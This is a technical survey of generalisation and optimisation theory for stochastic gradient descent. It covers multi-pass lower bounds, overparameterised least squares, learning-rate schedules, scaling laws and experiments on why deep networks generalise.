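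η√T + 1/(ηT).

With the textbook choice of n steps of size 1/√n, full-batch gradient descent brings the training loss to within about 1/√n of its minimum, but its excess risk can stay constant as n grows. One-pass SGD takes the same number of steps of the same size, computes 1/n as many gradients, and guarantees an excess risk of at most about 1/√n.

The difference comes from which training examples the iterate w can depend on. After a single full-gradient step, w depends on all of them. The slopes of the loss can then steer w towards a direction that no training example penalises, such as Feldman's unseen vector u. In the first pass of SGD, w depends only on past examples, so if none of them penalises a direction, a later example probably will.

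When η is tiny, the term η√T can stay small even over very long runs. For this case, Burla and Livni prove that gradient descent can have a generalisation gap of order √(ηT/n^(3/2)) when ηT is above √n. The upper bound is ηT/n once the other term is negligible. The two bounds are both 1/√n at ηT = √n and separate after that. With 10,000 examples and ηT = 10,000, the lower bound is about 0.1 and the upper bound is about 1, ignoring constant factors. Previous lower bounds for this regime needed training times exponential in n.

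### A good model with a high training loss

Koren, Livni, Mansour and Sherman found in 2022 that one-pass SGD can also fit its training set badly. On some convex problems, its output does worse on the examples it has used than on new ones. The training loss exceeds the minimum by order η√n, which is a constant for the usual step size η, while the risk on new data is within order 1/√n of the best.

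Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced the number of parameters this takes from order n² to about n log n. In their version, each vector has only about a 1/n² chance of belonging to an example's subset V, but there are so many vectors that one probably belongs to all of the first n/16 subsets and none of the rest. SGD stays at 0 for the first n/16 steps and then moves towards that vector, because no later example penalises it. The final parameters have a high loss on a sixteenth of the training set but almost never on a new example.

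On this problem, the training error and generalisation gap of one-pass SGD are both large, but they have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the population risk. Any explanation of one-pass SGD that adds a small training error to a small generalisation gap therefore fails here.

### The second pass

If SGD does well after one pass, one might expect a second pass to cause only a small loss of accuracy. Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved that it can be disastrous. From the end of the second pass on, the worst-case excess risk of SGD, with G = D = 1 and up to n passes, is of order

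1/(ηT) + η√T,

capped at a constant. After a single pass it is of order 1/(ηT) + η. The step size 1/√n is optimal for one pass, and makes the second bound constant after two.

The table gives the orders of magnitude for 10,000 examples, without constant factors and with values above 1 replaced by 1.

| Step size | 1 pass | 2 passes | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes | 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
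| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The lower bound comes from a loss with two parts. One is a version of Feldman's loss, in which each example is a random subset V of a huge set of vectors with entries 0 and 1, and w incurs a penalty if it points far enough along any vector in V. The other part is the same for every example. In its simplest form it is

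max{0, −w₁, …, −w_d},

multiplied by a constant. At w = 0 this has a kink, where a slope of zero is valid and so is a slope that moves any one coordinate up by a step.

1. In the first pass, SGD uses the zero slope and stays at w = 0, where its risk is optimal.
2. By the end of that pass it has used all n subsets. With probability at least ½, some vector u belongs to none of them.
3. In the second pass, SGD moves up one by one the coordinates in which u has a 1, until w = ηu. No training example penalises this direction, so nothing moves w back.
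4. A new example contains u with probability ½, so the population risk rises in proportion to the length of w, which is of order η√n.

For longer runs, a refined second part raises the coordinates to different heights, like a staircase, so w keeps moving and its length grows like η√T.

As described, the slopes in the second pass depend on all past examples, but a real gradient depends only on w and the current example. Vansover-Hager and colleagues fix this by encoding the past examples in the parameters themselves. The theorem then holds for any valid slope SGD uses at a kink and for any sequence of orders, including one fixed random order or a new order in each pass. It also covers the last iterate and every average of the final iterates, so the averaging schemes that help within one pass do not help here. If SGD draws examples with replacement, the same rate applies after about n log n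 steps, when it has probably drawn every example at least once.

The matching upper bound is the sum of Bassily's stability bound and the usual bound on the training loss. It includes a third term, ηT/n, which is no larger than η√T for up to n passes.

The construction uses about 512 parameters per example, and its constants are tiny. For runs of at least 34 passes with the usual step size, the proof guarantees an excess risk of at least about 0.00004, with probability ½. The loss has G = 4, so the one-pass guarantee is 4/√n, which is smaller than this only when n exceeds about nine billion. The theorem establishes how the worst case scales, but its proof does not show that a second pass is harmful at ordinary sample sizes. The theorem also does not establish how fast the risk rises during the second pass, because the lower bound applies only from the end of that pass.

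### Linear predictions, smooth losses and random data

These lower bounds all show that a bad problem exists. Burla and Livni stress that their result covers all accurate minimisers of one constructed problem, and does not show that minimisers fail on convex problems in general. They study worst cases because SGD and regularised ERM succeed on every convex problem in the class, so the success of these methods cannot depend on the minimisers being good.

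This failure cannot occur in some common problems. If the loss depends on w only through a linear prediction ⟨w, x⟩, as in logistic regression, uniform convergence holds at a rate of order BRG₀/√n in any dimension. Here B and R bound the lengths of w and x, and G₀ is the largest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. Every ERM in the ball of radius B then has a population loss close to the smallest in the ball. The same is true of the average iterate of SGD that draws with replacement with a step of order 1/√n, after one or more passes, because its training loss is low and the gap between training and population loss is small throughout the ball. For shuffled passes this does not follow immediately, since the ordinary bound on the training loss assumes independent draws. Vansover-Hager and colleagues list multi-pass SGD under uniform convergence as an open question.

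Supervised learning with convex losses usually uses linear predictions, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, but their counterexamples do not. For the loss to be convex in w for both positive and negative labels, the prediction must be essentially both convex and concave in w, and hence linear.

For smooth losses outside this class, the effect of further passes is unknown. By Hardt and colleagues' bound, the excess risk after K passes at the one-pass step size is at most of order K/√n, which rules out a collapse after two passes. Nobody has shown that the excess risk can grow that fast on a bounded set. Existing lower bounds for smooth losses let w grow without limit, which makes the learning task much harder. An example is the loss −zw, where z is ±1 with equal probability, w can be any real number, and gradient descent starts at w = 0. After T steps of size η, w is ηT times the sample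 mean of z, and the expected generalisation gap is exactly ηT/n. But when this gap reaches 1, w is typically of size √n, and so is the loss on a single example.

How multi-pass SGD behaves on typical data is a separate question, and answering it requires a model of the data. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, derive its exact path in the limit where n and d grow in proportion, for a non-convex model in which the output depends on a few linear combinations of the inputs. In general, this path differs both from gradient descent with very small steps and from the usual approximation of SGD as gradient descent plus continuous random noise, so SGD may settle in local minima of the training loss with different statistical properties. For least squares, similar calculations can be more detailed, including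 when there are more parameters than examples.

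## Least squares with more parameters than samples, 2018 to 2026

For least squares with a correct linear model, most of the guarantees so far contain a noise term of order ds²/n, where d is the number of parameters and s² the noise variance. With a million parameters and 10,000 examples, the ERM's formula ds²/(2n) gives 50 times the noise variance, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The formula also no longer applies, because infinitely many w fit the training data exactly and there is no single ERM. One pass of SGD still returns a single w, which can predict well if the features hardly vary in most directions.

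### Directions that SGD learns and directions it barely touches

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of H = E[xxᵀ], which are the curvatures of P along its principal directions. After n steps, an average fraction (1 − ηλ)^n, or about e^(−ηλn), of the starting error remains along a direction of curvature λ. If λ is well above 1/(ηn), the starting point has almost no effect on the final parameters in that direction. If λ is well below 1/(ηn), the parameters move only about a fraction ηλn of the way to w* in that direction.

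SGD picks up little noise in the flat directions for the same reason. Leaving feature noise aside, the average of n iterates that start at w* has an excess risk along this direction of

(s²/(2n)) × the mean of (1 − (1 − ηλ)^j)² over j = 1, …, n.

The mean is close to 1 for large λ, which gives the classical s²/(2n) per parameter, and about (ηλn)²/3 for small λ. The classical formula counts the full s²/(2n) for every direction, including those in which SGD has hardly moved.

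Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, turned this into a theorem. Let k* be the number of eigenvalues that are at least 1/(ηn), and define the *effective dimension* as

d_eff = k* + (ηn)² Σ_{i>k*} λᵢ².

(Their paper uses the name for k* alone.) Write δᵢ for the starting error along direction i and tr H for the sum of the eigenvalues. For a correct linear model and a constant step below 1/(α tr H), the average of all n iterates has an expected excess risk of at most 2B + 2V, where

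B = (1/(ηn)²) Σ_{i≤k*} δᵢ²/λᵢ + Σ_{i>k*} λᵢδᵢ²,

V = (s² + 2αA)/(1 − ηα tr H) · d_eff/n, with A = (1/(ηn)) Σ_{i≤k*} δᵢ² + Σ_{i>k*} λᵢδᵢ².

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. B is the bias, the error that would remain without label noise if SGD followed exact gradients. In the k* learned directions, it falls as 1/n² for a fixed step size. In the other directions, it is the error from not having learned them. The term with A comes from feature noise.

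The matching lower bound holds when the label noise is normal, n ≥ 500 and the step size is below 1/λ₁. The excess risk is then at least B/100 + s²d_eff/(50n), plus a multiple of A·d_eff/n. For normal features, the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants, which differ by a factor of at least 100.

The Markov-chain proof for finite d added up the correlations between iterates as if the run never ended, which gives every direction its full weight. Zou and colleagues stop the sum at n. They pay for this with a stronger assumption on the features,

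E[(xᵀMx)xxᵀ] ≤ α tr(HM) H for every positive semidefinite matrix M,

where earlier theorems needed it only for the identity matrix. Normal features satisfy it with α = 3. Rare features do badly: in the earlier example of two perpendicular unit vectors, one of them rare, α is at least 10,000. Only the analysis of the bias needs the stronger condition.

### A worked example

With eigenvalues 1/i², 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.16, ηn = 1,600, and the first 40 eigenvalues are at least 1/1,600. Those 40 directions contribute 40 to the effective dimension d_eff and the rest add about 13, for a total of about 53 with infinitely many parameters. With d = 100 the total is about 52. The theorem's noise term, which scales with d_eff/n, is therefore about 0.5% of the noise variance, before constants, for any d of 100 or more.

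For normal features, the constants in the upper bound multiply this by 9.5, which gives about 5%. The mean formula above gives about 0.14% without feature noise, so the theorem has the right dependence on the eigenvalues, but its constants are loose.

The bias depends on where w* lies. Suppose w* has a coordinate of 1 in every direction and SGD starts at 0, where the excess risk is 0.82. Then B is 0.033, and three quarters of it comes from the directions beyond the fortieth. B is much larger than the noise term if the noise variance is 1. A larger step would reduce the bias and raise the variance.

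How fast the excess risk falls depends on how fast the eigenvalues do. If the starting error has bounded length, the theorem gives these rates:

- for eigenvalues i^(−a) with a > 1, n^(−(a−1)/a);
- for eigenvalues e^(−i), (log n)/n;
- for eigenvalues 1/(i log²(i+1)), only 1/(log n)².

### Benign overfitting

*Benign overfitting* means that a model fits the noise in its training data and still does well on new data. Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 when this happens for the *minimum-norm interpolator*, the shortest w that fits every training example exactly. It happens only for a narrow class of covariance spectra. The interpolator's variance contains a term k/n, where k is the first index at which the eigenvalues after the kth add up to at least a constant times nλ_{k+1}. For eigenvalues 1/i², that sum is about 1/k and the next eigenvalue is about 1/k², so k has to be of order n. The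 interpolator's excess risk therefore stays above a constant fraction of the noise variance however many examples it gets, while SGD's excess risk tends to zero on the same problem.

The theorem for SGD bounds the risk on new data but not the training loss. Zou and colleagues show the overfitting in simulations with 2,000 parameters and noise variance 1. For one spectrum, SGD's training loss falls far below the noise level while its loss on new data approaches the best possible. For a second, SGD overfits and predicts badly. For a third, it predicts well and tends to forget the training examples.

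### Hard problems, where one pass is too short

To compare methods, theorists usually assume power laws for both the features and the target:

- the *capacity condition*, λᵢ ∝ i^(−a) with a > 1;
- the *source condition*, λᵢ(wᵢ*)² ∝ i^(−(1+ab)) with b > 0, where wᵢ* is the coordinate of w* along direction i.

Under these conditions, the part of the target in directions of curvature below λ contributes about λ^b to the risk. When b is small, much of the target lies in flat directions, which makes it hard to learn.

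Now let T = ηn be the total length of the steps. Starting from 0, averaged SGD learns the directions with curvature above 1/T, which leaves a bias of order T^(−b) as long as b is below 2. There are about T^(1/a) such directions, so the variance is of order T^(1/a)/n. The two balance at T = n^(a/(ab+1)), which gives an excess risk of

n^(−ab/(ab+1)).

No method has a better worst-case rate under these conditions. But the step size cannot exceed a constant, so in one pass T is at most of order n. One pass can therefore reach the balance point only if b ≥ 1 − 1/a. Dieuleveut and Bach had proved the optimal rate for these *easy* problems. On *hard* problems, with b < 1 − 1/a, the bias dominates even at the largest stable step size, and one pass achieves only n^(−b). The worked example with equal coordinates has a = 2 and b = ½, which puts it on the border between easy and hard.

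Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, proved that further passes close the gap. Their method draws examples with replacement, keeps the step size at 1/(4R²), where R bounds the length of the features, and averages the iterates. After n^(a/(ab+1)) steps, the excess risk is of the optimal order. With a = 4, b = ½ and a million examples, and ignoring constants, the excess risk is 0.001 after one pass and 0.0001 after 100 passes. A single pass would need 100 million fresh examples to reach 0.0001, so here repeated examples reduce the risk as much as new ones.

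In the previous section's worst case, a second pass could ruin the result. Least squares is better behaved, and the proof uses this by comparing SGD with gradient descent on the training loss. The proof also needs a condition that limits how unusual single examples can be. If only a weak form of this condition holds, several passes still improve on the n^(−b) rate, but the theorem no longer guarantees the optimal rate. In synthetic experiments with known a and b, the best number of passes grew with n as predicted.

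### Repeated passes against full gradient descent

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, made the comparison with gradient descent exact. Suppose some w fits every training example, as is almost always the case when d exceeds n, and let ŵ be the shortest such w. If SGD draws example i, its update is

w(t+1) − ŵ = (I − ηxᵢxᵢᵀ)(w(t) − ŵ).

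Averaging over the random draw replaces xᵢxᵢᵀ with its mean over the training set, which is the update of gradient descent. So for given data, the SGD iterate equals the gradient descent iterate on average. The excess risk is quadratic, and its expected value is therefore the risk at that average plus a term for the spread around it:

excess risk of SGD = excess risk of gradient descent + fluctuation error.

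The fluctuation error is positive, so gradient descent always predicts better than SGD with the same step size and number of steps. SGD's advantage is that each step takes less computation. For eigenvalues i^(−(1+r)) and a w* drawn from a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, both methods reach the rate n^(−r/(r+1)). Gradient descent takes about n steps of n gradients each. The last iterate of SGD needs much smaller steps to suppress the fluctuations, but it uses fewer gradients by a factor of about n^min(½, 1/(r+1)).

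That statement leaves out logarithms. For eigenvalues 1/i² and 10,000 examples, the saving without them is a factor of 100, but the bound on SGD's work contains (log n)^3.5, which is about 2,400. The guarantee favours SGD only above roughly two billion examples, although SGD already needed fewer gradients in the paper's experiments, with 128 examples and 256 parameters.

Averaged one-pass SGD is a stronger competitor on this problem, because the 2021 theorem gives it the same rate n^(−r/(r+1)) for this w* from only n gradients. The last iterate needs many more steps because nothing averages out its noise.

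### SGD against ridge regression

*Ridge regression* minimises the average squared error plus a penalty ρ‖w‖². With plenty of data, it leaves a fraction ρ/(λ + ρ) of the target unlearned along a direction of curvature λ. SGD with ηn = 1/ρ regularises about as strongly, but the error remaining in its later iterates falls like e^(−λ/ρ). At λ = 10ρ, ridge leaves 9% of the coefficient unlearned, while the last SGD iterate leaves about 0.005% on average. Reducing ridge's bias in the steep directions requires a smaller ρ, which adds noise in many flat ones.

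Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, compared the two with each method tuned. On some problems ridge needs nearly the square of the number of examples that tail-averaged SGD needs. In the other direction, SGD matches any ridge solution on normal features if it gets more examples by a factor of

(1 + S) · κ · log(κ√(SN)), with κ = tr H/(Nλ_N).

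N is the number of examples for ridge (with N ≤ d), and S is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. For eigenvalues 1/i, κ is about log d, so SGD needs only logarithmically more examples if d is polynomial in N. If the eigenvalues fall more slowly, the increase stays logarithmic only while d is not much larger than N. With d equal eigenvalues, κ is d/N. With S = 1, eigenvalues 1/i, a million parameters and N = 10,000, the factor is about 210. With eigenvalues 1/i² and the same N, κ alone is about 16,000, and the theorem no longer gives a useful comparison.

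Ridge regression generalises better than SGD when the signal is strong and lies in flat directions. SGD's step size cannot exceed about 1/tr H, so its regularisation cannot fall below about tr H/n, whereas the ridge penalty ρ can be as small as the problem requires.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, added gradient descent with early stopping. They assume that the features, after rescaling by H^(−½), have independent components with light tails, and that the linear model is correct. Their version of SGD returns the last iterate of one pass with geometrically shrinking steps. For power-law problems, the three methods reach the best possible rate in these ranges:

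| Method | Optimal rate when |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | b ≤ 2 |
| One-pass SGD | b ≥ 1 − 1/a |
| Gradient descent, stopped early | every b |

On every problem, gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than ridge regression if its stopping time is inversely proportional to the ridge penalty, and on some problems it is better by a power of n. It also dominates SGD in this sense when the eigenvalues fall fast and without gaps, as they do under any power law.

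Outside that class neither method dominates. Wu and colleagues used an idea from benign overfitting to construct problems on which optimally stopped gradient descent is worse than one-pass SGD by a power of n. A small example shows how reusing data can hurt. Suppose one direction has curvature 0.003, a vast number of others share a total curvature of 1, and the target lies entirely along the first. With 10,000 examples, each example has its own nearly unique combination of the small features. Gradient descent uses these combinations to fit part of each label, so it recovers at most about 97% of the coefficient, however long it runs. One-pass SGD uses a new combination at every step. With a step size of 0.25, the average of the last half of its iterates misses about 0.6% of the coefficient in expectation, compared with at least about 3% for gradient descent.

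### Scaling laws for linear regression

In a *scaling law*, the error falls as a power of the dataset size, the model size or the amount of computation. Such laws fit large neural networks well, and theorists can prove them for linear regression. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin et al., 2024) proves one for one-pass SGD on normal features.

The calculation above already contains the main terms. If the model uses only the M steepest directions, it leaves out a part of the target worth M^(−ab). For a = 2 and b = ½, the excess risk is then of order

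1/M + 1/√n.

With a million examples, extra parameters help until M is about 1,000. Beyond that they hardly matter, because SGD takes too few steps to learn the new directions or to fit noise in them.

These power laws rest on strong assumptions:

- The eigenvalues and the target follow power laws. For eigenvalues e^(−i) the rate is (log n)/n, and the exponents a and b are inputs that the theory does not predict.
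- The loss is the squared loss, the model is linear in fixed features, and the label noise has constant variance.
- The features have fourth moments like those of a normal distribution, or follow another model that makes the calculation possible.
- The results hold up to constant factors or in the limit of many steps.

### Step-size schedules and the exponent

Under these assumptions, the step-size schedule can change the exponent of the last iterate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, start from a formula that holds up to constants. With t_j the sum of the steps before step j, and T the sum of all n steps, the final excess risk is about

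T^(−b) + Σ_j η(j)² K(T − t_j), with K(τ) ≈ τ^(−(2−1/a)) for large τ.

K measures how much of the noise from step j survives. After a further distance τ, the noise has died out in directions with curvature above 1/τ. About τ^(1/a) directions have curvature near 1/τ, and each contributes a term of order 1/τ², so their total is of order τ^(1/a − 2), which gives the exponent.

With a constant step size, noise from the latest steps has no time to fade and adds a term of order η = T/n. If the step size falls to zero like (1 − t/n)^p towards the end, the noise term shrinks to T^(1/m)/n, where m is the smaller of a and p + 1. The table shows the result for a = 2.5 and b = 1 with a tuned step size, ignoring constants.

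| Steps | Rate | At n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, last iterate | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| Any fixed decreasing sequence, such as 1/√t, last iterate | no better exponent than ½ | 0.001 |
| Linear decay to zero (p = 1) | n^(−2/3) | 0.0001 |
| Cosine decay (p = 2) | n^(−5/7) | 0.00005 |
| Constant, average of the iterates | n^(−5/7) | 0.00005 |

The best possible rate here is n^(−5/7). Linear decay of the step size attains the best worst-case bound for general convex losses. It does not reach n^(−5/7) when a exceeds 2, because it does not suppress the noise from the most recent steps fast enough.

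Colomban, Bach and Schaipp (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features*, kept the step constant and then let it fall linearly to zero over the last fraction c of the run. Any fixed c above zero gives the same exponent as linear decay from the start. The choice of c affects only the constant, which is smallest at c = 1. For the values in the table, decay over the last 20% of the run gives an excess risk 41% higher in the limit than linear decay throughout, and decay over the last 5% makes it 2.2 times as high.

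Colomban and colleagues get exact constants by assuming that each example varies along only one principal direction, which splits the problem into one-dimensional problems. Their conditions cover only easy problems. Convergence to the limit is also slow. For a = 2.5, the relative error of their formula for the noise falls only like n^(−0.1), which is still about 25% after a million steps, ignoring constants.

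On hard problems, Li and colleagues find that the best schedule holds the step at the largest stable value for most of the run and decays it only at the end. With a = 4, b = ½ and a million examples, the decay takes up about 14% of the run, ignoring constants, and this share shrinks as n grows. They also prove that no choice of bounded steps brings the error of the last iterate of one-pass SGD below order n^(−b) in the worst case. With a suitable power decay of the step, the last iterate attains the optimal rate on easy problems and n^(−b) on hard ones, without the logarithmic factors in earlier results.

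*Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that SGD can reach the same two rates by keeping the step size constant and increasing the batch size during the run, instead of shrinking the step size. This takes fewer updates.

The limit n^(−b) applies to SGD but not to all single-pass methods. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses an update that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Gradient noise smooths the sign, so the method behaves like SGD on a problem with eigenvalues √λᵢ and learns flat directions sooner. For a = 4 and b = ½, it reaches the optimal rate n^(−2/3) in a single pass, compared with n^(−1/2) for SGD. The proof treats the updates as a continuous random process and requires each coordinate of w to be a principal direction of the features.

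## What the bounds explain about deep networks

The guarantees so far need a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. The smallest example is a network with two layers of one weight each, u and v, trained to map the input 1 to the output 1. Its loss is ½(1 − uv)². The loss is zero at both (2, ½) and (½, 2), but it is about 0.16 halfway between them, where convexity would require it to be zero.

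### What one epoch guarantees without convexity

Half of the one-pass argument does not use convexity. Because w(t) has not been trained on the next example, that example's loss and gradient are unbiased estimates of P(w(t)) and ∇P(w(t)), for any network, optimiser and step size. Aitchison (2024) concludes in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* that training for a single epoch directly optimises the expected loss on new data.

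The loss on each fresh batch differs from the population risk P(w(t)) by an amount with mean zero given the past, so these differences average out over a run. If the loss on a batch has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average loss over 10,000 batches is typically within 0.001 of the average population risk of the iterates. A network therefore cannot overfit unnoticed in its first epoch. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) noted that the training loss over the last few batches approximates the test loss.

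When each training example is used only once, its loss before the update is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, but the expected loss can still rise. For example, when SGD estimates a mean with a constant step of 0.1 and starts exactly at the true mean m, its excess risk rises from 0 to about 0.026, and the losses on the new examples reflect this rise. Aitchison's argument therefore requires small steps. It concerns overfitting in the sense of overconfident predictions. Its practical conclusion is that Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible models to avoid overconfidence, should bring no such advantage in one-epoch training.

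Even with small steps, Aitchison's argument guarantees only a local optimum of P. It also assumes that no example occurs twice, but web text contains many duplicates.

### Small gradients instead of small excess risk

The proof of the 1/√T rate used convexity to turn a statement about gradients into one about risk, and that step fails for deep networks. In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero at u = v = 0, so SGD that starts there stays there, even though the risk is ½ and the minimum risk is 0.

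Theorists therefore prove that SGD finds a point with a small gradient. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, assumed that P is L-smooth and that the gradient noise has variance at most s². By smoothness, a step of size η gives

E[P(w(t+1))] ≤ E[P(w(t))] − (η − Lη²/2) E‖∇P(w(t))‖² + Lη²s²/2.

Let Δ be the starting risk minus the lowest possible risk. The total decrease over T steps cannot exceed Δ, so for η ≤ 1/L adding up the inequalities yields

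(1/T) Σ E‖∇P(w(t))‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηLs².

With the best step size, the right side is 2s√(2ΔL/T). For Δ = L = s = 1 and a million steps, a typical gradient has length at most about 0.05. Reducing this bound on the length tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. Ghadimi and Lan's method returns an iterate picked at random, because without convexity the average of several good points can be a bad point.

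No method that relies on noisy gradients can do better in the worst case. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding a point with a gradient of length ε takes at least order ΔLs²/ε⁴ queries. The proof uses a chain-like function in which each gradient reveals at most one new relevant coordinate, and any point with a gradient shorter than ε has moved along order ΔL/ε² of these coordinates. The oracle reveals the next coordinate only with probability of order ε²/s², so each one takes order s²/ε² queries on average. Multiplying the number of coordinates by the queries per coordinate gives the bound.

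For convex functions the corresponding terms add instead of multiplying, so the number of queries is of order √(ΔL)/ε + s²/ε². With ε = 0.01 and the other quantities equal to 1, that is about 10,000 queries, compared with 100 million without convexity. Computing two gradients on the same example, as SVRG does, lowers the 100 million to about a million if the gradients on single examples also change smoothly.

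Both figures concern the length of the gradient, and a small gradient does not bound how far P is from its minimum. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) cites Nemirovski and Yudin's result that the number of evaluations needed to minimise smooth functions of d parameters globally grows at least like (1/ε)^d. With ε = 0.1 and 100 parameters, that is 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Training succeeds on networks with billions of parameters, so their losses must have some structure that smooth functions in general lack.

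Many networks are not smooth either, because their activation functions have kinks. *Random Scaling and Momentum for Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization* (2024) gives matching upper and lower bounds of order ε^(−7/2) for such functions, but for a weaker target, which is roughly that the gradient averaged over nearby points is small.

### Flat directions, large steps and AdamW

The two-weight network also violates the assumptions about curvature. Its minima form the curve uv = 1. At each minimum the curvature is zero along the curve and u² + v² across it, so the condition number κ is infinite. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative inputs with zero, have the same kind of flat direction at every hidden unit, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the predictions unchanged. A guarantee that holds only after a multiple of κ examples,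 such as that of streaming SVRG, therefore never applies to these losses.

This loss has no single smoothness constant L, because the curvature at a minimum, u² + v², can be arbitrarily large. Ghadimi and Lan require steps below 2/L because, on a quadratic with curvature h, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh, so the error grows once h exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.5, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, but not at (2, ½), where the curvature is 4.25 and each step enlarges a small error by about 12%.

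In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained real networks with full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature of the training loss usually rose to about this limit, 2/η, and then stayed close to it. They called this regime the *edge of stability*. The loss no longer fell at every step, but it kept falling over longer periods. The inequality that starts the non-convex proof does not guarantee progress in this regime.

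Most language models are not trained with plain SGD either. The usual optimiser, AdamW, divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of how large that coordinate's gradients have been, adds momentum and shrinks the weights a little at every step. The theorems on SGD do not cover AdamW, but the argument about fresh batches still applies because it does not depend on how the optimiser computes w(t).

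### Networks that fit random labels

Most networks before the era of large language models trained for many epochs, so any explanation of their performance on new data had to relate it to their training loss. The standard explanation was that the model, or the training algorithm, cannot fit arbitrary data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images, by replacing every training label with a random one and leaving the networks and training settings unchanged. The table gives results without data augmentation or weight decay.

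| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.6 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

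On ImageNet, with a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning.

A uniform convergence bound over everything these networks can represent must allow for the gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy on random labels, so it is useless for the true labels too. Uniform stability also fails, because it is defined by the worst case over datasets and so does not depend on whether the labels are real. Explicit regularisation does not explain why the networks generalise on true labels either. Inception's test accuracy on true labels was 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay, not much above the 85.75% without them.

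Zhang and colleagues observed that the networks began to fit the random labels only after several passes through the data. The one-epoch argument explains why they could not fit them during the first pass. Every example is new to the network in that pass, and a label drawn at random from ten classes is unpredictable, so the expected log loss on each example is at least log 10, or 2.3, for every network. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the experiment as a puzzle, because the algorithm generalises well even though the class of functions it can fit is not simple.

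One reply was that the bound should cover only the parameters that SGD finds. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter showed that this can fail as well. A version of their linear example has 1,000 training examples with feature vectors x and labels y of ±1. In each example, one feature equals the label, and ten million others contain random noise with a total squared length of 4,000. One step of full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from zero, gives weights proportional to the sum of yx over the training set.

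On a new example, the label feature adds 1,000 to the score for the correct class, while the noise adds or subtracts about 40, so the classifier is practically never wrong. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a dataset that is exactly as likely as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong, because each example's own noise now subtracts about 4,000. So for almost every training set, there is a classifier that the algorithm could have returned from another sample and that is nearly perfect on new data but wrong on every example in the set. No bound that holds for all such classifiers at once can be useful. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained two-layer network.

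Their result rules out one method of proof, but it does not affect one-pass guarantees, which do not rely on comparing training and test loss over a set of parameters.

### Reused data against fresh data

If one-pass training is easier to analyse, it helps to know how much reusing data changes the result. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) split a network's test error into two parts: the test error it would have after the same number of training steps on fresh data, and the difference that reuse makes, which they called the bootstrap error.

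CIFAR-10 has far too few images for this measurement, so Nakkiran and colleagues generated about six million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. They trained each network twice with identical code, once on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and once on five million images in a single pass. They stopped both runs when the training error of the 50,000-image run fell below 1%, and compared the *soft error*, which is one minus the probability the network gives the correct class.

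The two soft errors were close for a range of standard architectures and learning rates. For 500 randomly generated convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, they were often within 3% of each other. A second experiment with real photographs of dogs and birds gave similar results, although its "fresh" data was a set of 155,000 images that the network saw up to eight times.

The framework turns the question of generalisation into one about how fast SGD learns from fresh data. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent every function the first can. Both fitted the 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned much faster when trained on fresh data, and each network's test curve was nearly the same whether it trained on the 50,000 images or on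 fresh data. One-pass theory concerns how fast SGD lowers P with fresh examples, but none of its theorems predicts the speed of either network.

Excess risk bounds control the loss, and the test loss diverged drastically between the two settings even where the soft error agreed. A network that has fitted its training set becomes very confident, and a wrong prediction made with probability 0.999 adds 6.9 to the log loss but at most 1 to the soft error. The gap between the settings was also larger for small training sets and without data augmentation, and it can be large in linear regression.

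*Generalizing similarity in noisy setups* (2022) later tested the framework with noisy labels, training networks to judge whether two images are similar. The noise raised the test error with both fresh and reused data, but more with reused data.

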